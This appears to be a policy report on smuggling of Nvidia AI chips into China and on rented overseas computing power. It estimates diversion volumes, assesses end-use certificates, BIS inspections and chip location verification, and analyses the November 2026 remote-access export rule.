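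Evidence since April supports both lower and higher estimates. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, the simplified total falls to about 430,000. Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her, and some of those chips may be among Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the report is accurate and most of the chips are not in Epoch AI's list, the median is probably too low.

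### Diverted chips compared with lawful and Chinese ones

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had acquired about 460,000 H100-equivalents through lawful imports and 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, mostly Huawei, for a total of 1.36 million. The share that smuggling adds depends on which estimate of smuggled chips is used.

| Estimate through 2025 | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of chips inside China |
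|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 290,000 | 18% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 452,000 | 25% |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 54% |

These shares leave out the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies use remotely.

For 2024 alone, Grunewald and Fist put the smuggled share of China's newly acquired computing power lower, at a median of 10% for training and 6% for running models, partly because they counted all the Huawei chips China could assemble from 2 to 3 million components made in Taiwan.

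Smuggled chips probably contribute more to training than their share of total computing power suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always reach their advertised speed, and developers need their best chips, including smuggled Blackwells, for training. But Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them may be harder to keep running.

Lawful imports have remained small in 2026. Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences. If smuggling had continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, it would have supplied roughly ten times as much computing power as these imports over the same period. Epoch AI does not assume that smuggling continued at that rate, because prosecutors have disrupted several large operations.

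Many more chips may be in Hong Kong lawfully. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s there awaiting Beijing's approval. That would nearly equal Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smugglers delivered through 2025. The report is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, however, because 600,000 H200s would cost at least $15 billion and Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October.

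Chinese chipmakers cannot yet replace the foreign chips that export controls restrict. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory.

### Whether the prosecutions fit the estimates

The cases in Florida, Texas, New York, California and Singapore involve between $2.1 billion and $3.4 billion of goods, depending on how many of the Supermicro servers went to China. This range is a generous count of diverted goods, because the Texas figure includes attempted exports and nobody has established where the Singapore servers ended up. At $350,000 per eight-chip server, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be worth about $20 billion, so the goods in the criminal cases equal 10 to 16% of that value.

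The prosecutions are consistent with the estimates but do not confirm them, because they would also be consistent with a total half or twice as large. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both used the Supermicro indictment to set their figures, so that case is not independent evidence for them.

ChinaTalk's 2025 median rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after that indictment. An estimate of hidden smuggling should already allow for undiscovered schemes, so a newly discovered case need not raise the total. The 30% increase from one indictment suggests that the earlier figure was not very reliable.

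Press investigations indicate a larger trade than the court cases do. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation of the three months after Washington tightened its controls in 2025. Epoch AI converts that $1 billion to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Four quarters at that rate would total 176,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Some of these chips may also be part of the Supermicro case.

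### Nvidia's and officials' statements about the scale

In May 2025 Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion. The guilty pleas in Texas and New York have since made that claim untenable. Nvidia later called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

That description is reasonable for Nvidia's worldwide business, but it understates the chips' importance to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that could be a third of the computing power in China. Epoch AI has also judged that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American companies.

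American officials have put values on individual cases but do not appear to have published a total. ChinaTalk has expressed hope that the government keeps a credible estimate in secret. Officials have become more critical of particular companies, including Megaspeed, as the cases have accumulated. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that officials have also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

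## End-use certificates and inspections: what they catch and miss

Chip smuggling is hard to measure partly because officials rarely see what happens to goods after a sale. They rely mostly on the buyer's end-use certificate, and in a small share of cases they also send an inspector.

### What the buyer signs

The standard American certificate is Form BIS-711, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that will receive the goods and use them as stated. The purchaser is the company that buys them, and may be a different company.

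| Block | What goes in it | What a licensing officer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ultimate consignee | Name, address and telephone number | A name to screen and an address to visit |
| 2. Disposition or use | A choice of boxes, such as using the goods or reselling them | What the company says it intends |
| 3. Nature of business | The consignee's trade and its relationship with the exporter | Whether the order fits the business, if the answer is true |
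| 4. Additional information | Anything else relevant | Often nothing |
| 5. Assistance | Outsiders who helped to prepare the form | Whether a broker took part, if the signer admits it |
| 6. Consignee's signature | Signature, name and title | Who accepts responsibility |
| 7. Purchaser's signature | The same, if the purchaser is a different company | Who else accepts responsibility |
| 8. Exporter's certification | Confirmation that nobody altered the form after the others signed | That the exporter passed on what it received |

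The instructions reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* do not let a freight forwarder or other intermediary be named as the ultimate consignee. This prevents honest mistakes but does not stop front companies, because they do not describe themselves as intermediaries. Buyers may also provide the same information on company letterhead instead of the form. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, the letterhead is not evidence of who signed, where the goods are going or what they are for.

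The signers certify that the facts are "true and correct to the best of our knowledge", in the wording quoted in Shipping Solutions' *Form BIS-711*. They also promise not to pass the goods on in breach of American rules. If their plans change, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to send the exporter a new statement promptly. Because they certify the facts only to the best of their knowledge, a local director who was told very little by the real buyer could sign truthfully.

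For some licensed sales to China, BIS also requires a statement from the Chinese government. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations specifies that a commerce ministry official must sign the statement and add the ministry's seal. This makes it harder to forge but doesn't stop smugglers who claim that the goods are going to Malaysia.

An honest buyer learns from an end-use certificate which resales the rules forbid, can instruct its staff to avoid them, and could lose its business if it breaks its word. A dishonest buyer can show the certificate to the distributor, the bank and the forwarder. The seller can also produce it later as evidence of good faith, much as Blue Coat could point to the false end users its distributor had named.

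### Who checks it, and what happens if it is false

The exporter, which earns money only if it accepts the order, checks the certificate first. If the sale needs a licence, officials at BIS and usually the Defense, Energy and State Departments can then review it. Otherwise, officials may never see a certificate. AI servers going to Malaysia, for example, usually needed no licence until November 2026.

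Officials do not always see what their own government knows about a buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that few Defense and Energy staff can open the classified website where BIS keeps its assessments of foreign companies' reliability. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know an assessment existed.

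A false certificate can lead to prosecution, a fine, a refusal of future licences or a place on the Entity List. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, put the maximum civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). This is not much of a threat to a shell company with no American assets, whose owners can register another. But a false certificate gives prosecutors a written lie, which is often easier to prove than what somebody knew.

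### What inspectors find

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. GAO counted 1,033 in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, so each would have made about 135 checks a year, or more than two a week.

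Inspections cover only a small share of exports to China and Hong Kong. The figures below come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), and the last column is exports divided by the number of checks.

| Fiscal year | US exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
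| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

These ratios make coverage look worse than it is. BIS has objected to them because most American exports, such as farm goods, are harmless or outside its authority. A fairer measure would be the share of sensitive shipments that officers check. But when the Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments to inspect, BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

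The poor follow-up is harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in BIS's system long after the deadline, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned this from the auditors, because the system does not send reminders about overdue checks.

The best published breakdown of results concerns goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus, in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Officers made 676 of these checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023:

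- 544 (80%) were favourable, meaning that the buyer was complying.
- 38 (6%) were unfavourable, meaning that officers found signs of a violation.
- 94 (14%) were unverified, meaning that officers could not complete the check, for example because the company refused or they could not find it.

BIS cites the combined 20% as evidence that its checks work. The checks do find problems, but BIS did not always act on them. It failed to open an investigative lead after 7 of the 38 unfavourable results, and it left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off its internal watch list. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

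The State Department licenses arms exports and inspects buyers through its Blue Lantern programme. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025, and 27% were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The year before, the share was more than a third. The most common reason in 2025 was refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In another nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. BIS would class a refusal as unverified, so the 27% is more comparable to BIS's 20% than to its 6%.

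### Why these results do not give a diversion rate

Officials inspect buyers when something about the buyer, the goods or the destination worries them. The share of inspections with bad results may therefore greatly overstate how common diversion is among all buyers. It could also understate it, since careful diverters avoid looking suspicious and may pass an inspection.

Blue Lantern's regional figures show how unstable such rates are. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of unfavourable results rose from 17% to 50% in South and Central Asia and fell from 41% to 22% in Europe. South and Central Asia had only roughly 16 of about 390 new checks (4%), so a few cases can change its rate sharply. Diversion itself is very unlikely to have tripled there and halved in Europe within a year.

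Random checks would measure diversion better, but they would catch few diverters. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 2,000 buyers, officials check 100 of them at random each year, and a check exposes diversion half the time. For a buyer that is diverting goods:

- the chance of a check in a given year is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%
- the chance that officials catch it that year is 5% × 0.5 = 2.5%
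- the chance that they catch it within three years is 1 − 0.975³ = 7.3%

To have an even chance of catching it within three years, officials would need to check about 825 buyers a year.

Good targeting requires far fewer checks. If officials could narrow the search to 200 buyers, the same 100 checks would give them a 25% chance of catching a diverter in that group each year, and a 58% chance over three years. They would have no chance of catching one outside it.

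BIS's targeting does not seem very good. The Inspector General's Russia audit found that the bureau's specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know about or use the bureau's main guidelines.

### Money and staff

BIS blames a lack of resources for much of this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

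| Fiscal year | Enforcement funding | Officers abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | 12 | Peters; Axios |
| 2026 | $122 million | 25 | Kessler |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 65 | Kessler |

The 2025 staffing figure comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The 2026 budget is about a quarter of the value of the servers that prosecutors say Supermicro's executives and their partners diverted in three weeks.

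If 65 officers each made 135 visits a year, BIS could carry out nearly 8,800 checks, almost five times as many as in 2025. In the illustration, five times as many random checks would raise the chance of catching a diverter within three years from 7% to 33%, so most diverters would still get through.

The number of officers matters less if they are posted in the wrong places. Kessler did not tell Congress how many of the 25 work in Southeast Asia, where most of the known chip routes run. In 2025, officers often covered several countries each, and dozens of countries had none, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, so it is hard to judge whether 65 is the right number.

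### How a diverter can pass an inspection

Most visits come too late to prevent a diversion. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in 2025 took place before BIS decided on a licence. For the rest, the goods had already left, and officers could at most discover that they were missing. BIS also tells the foreign government or the company in advance of a visit, which gives a diverter time to prepare, as the brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly did with dummy servers. The November 2026 licensing rule should help, because officials can now visit a buyer in Malaysia before approving the sale, although they will have many more applications to review.

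American officers need the host government's consent to enter a foreign company's premises. To press governments to give it, BIS announced in October 2022 that it would put companies on the Unverified List if their government prevented a check for 60 days, and could move them to the Entity List after another 60. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 the following year. The policy probably explains much of the increase, though it works only on companies that want to keep buying American goods.

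A visit works well for exposing an invented company, because an officer can see that the address is a flat or a mailbox. It works less well against a genuine company that is hiding the real buyer. The officer may also visit the wrong party. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of firearms exports, pointed out that a check on a freight forwarder may confirm that it handles goods properly without establishing where they end up.

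Even a company with a real data centre full of working servers can send them to China after the officer leaves. The certificate obliges the company to report a change of plan, but a diverter will ignore that. Genuine government buyers break their promises too. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign recipients of American arms, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025).

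The sellers who know a buyer best may also have a reason not to look closely, and the same can be true of inspectors. Where BIS has no officer, it sometimes asks Commerce Department trade promotion staff to make the visit. GAO noted that these staff might have introduced the American seller to the distributor they are inspecting.

### Making sellers ask more questions

Sellers must already investigate red flags, but hardly anyone checks how well they do it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that chip companies were not required to undergo a meaningful outside review of their export compliance. Its majority staff accused some firms of "cursory checks on their customers" and of disowning their distributors' role in supplying Russia, as quoted in Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*. AI servers are much more expensive and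 less numerous than the ordinary chips that reach Russia, so their sellers have less excuse for not knowing their customers.

A stronger duty could require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a power contract before a large sale and remote tests of the servers afterwards. An outside auditor could review a sample of the seller's decisions. Few honest customers spending $100 million would find this a great burden.

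The expected penalty also has to exceed the profit. A chip designer with an assumed margin of 60% would lose money on average only if the chance of a maximum fine were above 30%, three times the figure for Blue Coat's distributor. This calculation leaves out prison and the loss of export privileges, which may worry executives more. Peters has told Congress that the current fines are too low to deter violations.

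BIS is at least imposing larger penalties. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, the maximum of $252 million for supplying a company on the Entity List. Penalties of that size give compliance staff a better argument when a sales team wants to accept a doubtful order.

### Paying people to report smuggling

Employees often know things that a certificate or inspection would not reveal. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), and the bill then went to the House. It would create a programme for people who report chip smuggling.

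Rewards for informants could be large. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases. At those rates, an informant would receive $25 million to $76 million of the Applied Materials fine.

Suppose rewards doubled the yearly chance that each member of a smuggling ring exposes it, from the 2% assumed earlier to 4%. The chance of exposure within a year would rise from 45% to 71% for a ring of 30 people and from 10% to 18% for a ring of five. Rewards would therefore work best against large schemes, and against sellers whose staff have doubts about a customer. They would do less against a few relatives with no American assets, because BIS could not collect a fine to share. BIS would also need investigators to follow the tips.

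### Checking where a chip is

Location verification tests the chip directly, so it does not depend on the buyer's word. In the most discussed design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay means at most about 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within about 800 km of the server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 1,200 km. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

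The signature prevents another computer in Singapore from answering for a chip in China. If that computer forwarded the question to China, the extra distance would lengthen the delay. The method also addresses two weaknesses of a visit, because an empty casing cannot sign anything and the server can repeat the test every day.

The test has its own weaknesses. A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. Locations close to China are difficult to verify. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the border, so a reply would have to arrive within about two milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. If somebody extracted the key, another machine could impersonate the chip. A chip that never replies may be in China, under repair or switched off, so regulators would have to decide how long a chip may go without replying.

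Nvidia has preferred a voluntary approach. In December 2025 it described optional software that would let data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. A smuggler would not install it, though honest operators may find it useful for tracking stock.

The Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. The original version would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement, according to Legis1. A later text, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would allow a year and call for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

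The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-July it was likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Banks.

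The main security objection is that a compulsory chip feature gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the requirement could weaken the systems the chips run. The risk depends on the design. Having the chip sign a number is much less risky than letting an outsider switch it off, but any software that answers outside messages can contain bugs.

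The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says timing tests would not enable government surveillance. The tests need not reveal what a chip is computing, but someone would still hold a record of roughly where every customer's chips are, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to see.

Trust may be the hardest problem, because foreign buyers have to believe that the chip does nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Some industry groups fear that the bill would reduce their foreign sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the opposite, because Washington could approve more exports if it could confirm where the chips were. That seems plausible for Malaysia or the Gulf states, whose main alternative may be no licence, but less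 so for buyers who already distrust American hardware.

A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia, and the chip would pass every location check because it never moves.

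## Rented computing power: foreign subsidiaries, cloud firms and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot import an AI chip can rent one abroad. Its engineers log in to a data centre in Malaysia from China, upload their data and code, and download the trained model. This is much the same as owning the chips, except that the data centre's operator can cut off the company's access.

A Chinese company can sign the rental contract itself, have a subsidiary in Singapore sign it, or buy time from a cloud reseller that rents chips in bulk. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies use about a million H100-equivalents remotely. That is more than twice its median estimate of smuggled chips through 2025, so Chinese companies may well get more computing power from renting than from smuggling.

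### Why renting was usually legal

American export rules apply when a controlled item moves to another country or passes to another user. When somebody in Shanghai logs in to a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move or pass to another user. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, eight years before it began to control AI chips.

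Whether an arrangement was legal therefore depended mainly on who bought the chips. The older controls on weapons and military uses still applied, but renting to an ordinary commercial customer did not trigger them.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company or its Singapore subsidiary | Generally lawful | Licence needed to bring in the chips, and to supply the Chinese company above a threshold |
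| The Singapore subsidiary buys the chips itself | Licence needed since 2023, according to BIS, though some exporters doubted this after May 2025 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| An operator claims it will rent out the chips but sends them to China | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A Chinese company uses chips in an American data centre | Lawful | Still lawful |

The first row now looks less certain, because in its November notice BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". BIS describes its existing rules as requiring a licence to export chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent, and part of the dispute may be over what "for" means. A Malaysian operator that ordered chips to fulfil a contract with a Chinese tenant arguably bought them for that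 tenant, even though it kept them. The operator could reply that BIS had twice told the industry that renting out computing power was not its concern.

### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

*How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a construction site the size of 117 football fields in Senawang, an hour from Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company plans to use Nvidia's chips. *Jensen Huang’s affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026) identifies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as users of American computing power through the region's data centres. Sier blames "patchy enforcement" of the export controls, while the Journal describes a gap in the rules, which is more accurate for ordinary rentals because there was no rule to enforce.

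*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of them. By the end of September, American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into such companies. The count measures how common Chinese involvement is, but not how many chips Chinese companies rent, since a builder with one small Chinese shareholder counts the same as one that works only for ByteDance.

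These data centres can also make smuggling easier to hide. In the Florida and Texas cases, transfers from China to small American companies were strong evidence of wrongdoing. But a Malaysian operator with a real Chinese tenant has an innocent explanation for such transfers, and for ordering thousands of chips. The Journal reports that the region's data centres have supplied lawful computing power and also provided cover for alleged smuggling.

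### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS used a 2018 law to skip the usual public comment beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

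The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS did not write it alone and may not have written it at all. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they knew of no precedent for this.

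The rule creates two licence requirements. The first concerns end use. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will give significant computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data centre is located and whatever its owner's nationality. It also covers indirect access, such as computing power sold through a reseller.

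Officials will decide these rental applications case by case. If a Chinese company's subsidiary applies to buy the same chips, officials start from a presumption of denial, so renting is still easier to get approved.

The rule controls the chips and does not treat renting them out as an export, so BIS had to deal separately with chips that have already arrived. If a data centre later takes on Chinese tenants above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. An operator that buys chips for a Thai bank therefore needs a licence to switch them to Alibaba a year later.

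Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants will be. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

The exemption lets Microsoft bring chips into Malaysia without a destination licence, but the end-use requirement still applies if Microsoft plans to rent a large block of them to a Chinese company.

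The same rule repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, including its control on model weights.

### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips that serve the Chinese-owned customers. BIS also uses TPP, a measure of speed, to decide which chips need a licence for China. The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 of either chip.

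| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips an operator can supply without crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

The 758 H100s would be a small installation by the industry's standards. They would fill 95 servers, cost about $33 million at $350,000 a server and draw about a megawatt. A 100-megawatt data centre could hold around 80,000 H100s.

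Still, 758 chips are enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, 758 chips would take about five months. The threshold would therefore allow a Chinese company to repeat that work abroad, but would stop it from renting the tens of thousands of chips that larger training runs need.

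An operator cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to keep the chips that serve Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest.

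Commercial recommender systems, which select the videos or products shown to a user, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it will be hard to enforce. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, for TikTok, and also trains large AI models. An operator that rents it 5,000 chips for recommendations would have to find out whether ByteDance was also using some of them for other work, such as training those models.

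Data centres that already served Chinese-owned customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says that those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty, since breaching a licence requirement normally leads to a fine or prosecution. BIS may doubt that it can punish a foreign operator merely for continuing a service with lawfully imported chips. The threat is still serious for any operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips. Goods already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work by the news site AIAIAI.FYI.

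### How well the rule copes with front companies

A front company can rent chips more easily than it can smuggle them. Renting requires no false shipping papers or dummy servers, and an inspector who visits the data centre will find every chip in place.

BIS expects operators and exporters to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership, which should catch a Chinese company's declared subsidiary. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent is and on what the operator knows, so a Singapore start-up whose registered owner is a local resident would pass, as it would when buying chips. A minority Chinese shareholding does not trigger the rule by itself.

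But an operator can learn much more about a tenant than a seller can learn about a buyer. Over a relationship that lasts for years, the operator can see where users log in from, where the data goes and who pays each month, and it may talk to the tenant's engineers every week. Tenants can disguise their connections by routing them through other countries, as Hacking Team's customers did, but it is hard to do this for years without a mistake. An operator that discovers the real user can end the access that day, whereas nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. Operators may be reluctant to look, however, because a large tenant may provide half their income.

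Splitting an order is harder to detect. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. It then has 2,800 chips, nearly four times the threshold, but no operator has supplied more than 11.1 million TPP or has any reason to know about the others. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows that down, but well for running a finished model, since each site can answer its own users' requests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them overseas.

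The BIS notice does not make clear whether the threshold covers all of a data centre's tenants with a Chinese parent together or each one separately. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" with a Chinese parent and in another to computing power for "an entity". If the threshold covers them together, as Morrison Foerster's summary suggests, the 85 large data centres in the Times analysis could supply about 64,000 H100s without a licence, only 6% of the million or so that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent worldwide. If it applies to each tenant separately, a data centre with twenty unrelated Chinese tenants could supply twenty times as much, and a tenant could rent more without a licence by splitting into several front companies that appear unrelated. BIS should clarify this in the final rule.

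Resold cloud time is probably the most serious weakness. In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), an unnamed industry source says that a customer renting a cluster in Thailand could pass it on to a user in a restricted country. The rule covers this if the operator knows about it, but with two or three resellers in between, only the last one may know the user's name. It is also unclear whether a reseller that owns no chips would need its own licence, because it sells access and transfers no hardware.

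### Operators and lenders

In early November, before the rule was released, Nvidia began requiring its overseas cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". The government's limit is much tighter for a large provider. A company with 10,000 H100s, all rented at the same price, could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's quota, more than six times as many as the rule allows without a licence. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after BIS released the rule, Nvidia told customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

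The effects were quick. *No Red Flags*, the SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites a Korean report that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal by 25 November. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. These figures measure disruption in the first weeks, when nobody knew how readily BIS would grant licences, and some of the business may return.

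Banks could enforce the rules better than inspectors. A lender that may lose its money if BIS cuts off a borrower has good reason to ask who the tenants are, and it can ask before construction starts.

Customers who can no longer rent computing power may also go back to smuggling chips. Even before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

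### Governments and the case for tighter rules

Malaysia has the most to lose. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion). A former manager of a Malaysian project said up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". The manager also said operators had reserved electricity far ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients, so some of that capacity may have been doubtful anyway. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, was less gloomy. He thought investors had become choosier but had not left.

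The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 24 November, the trade ministry ordered that data centre operators be told not to host or serve them, and said that Malaysia would not let itself become a channel for evasion. It has good reason to be careful, because BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. In Thailand, The Nation's source expected American cloud companies to take customers from local ones, which must wait for licences and pay for more customer checks.

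China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but named none (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, when both sides had reason to keep their options open.

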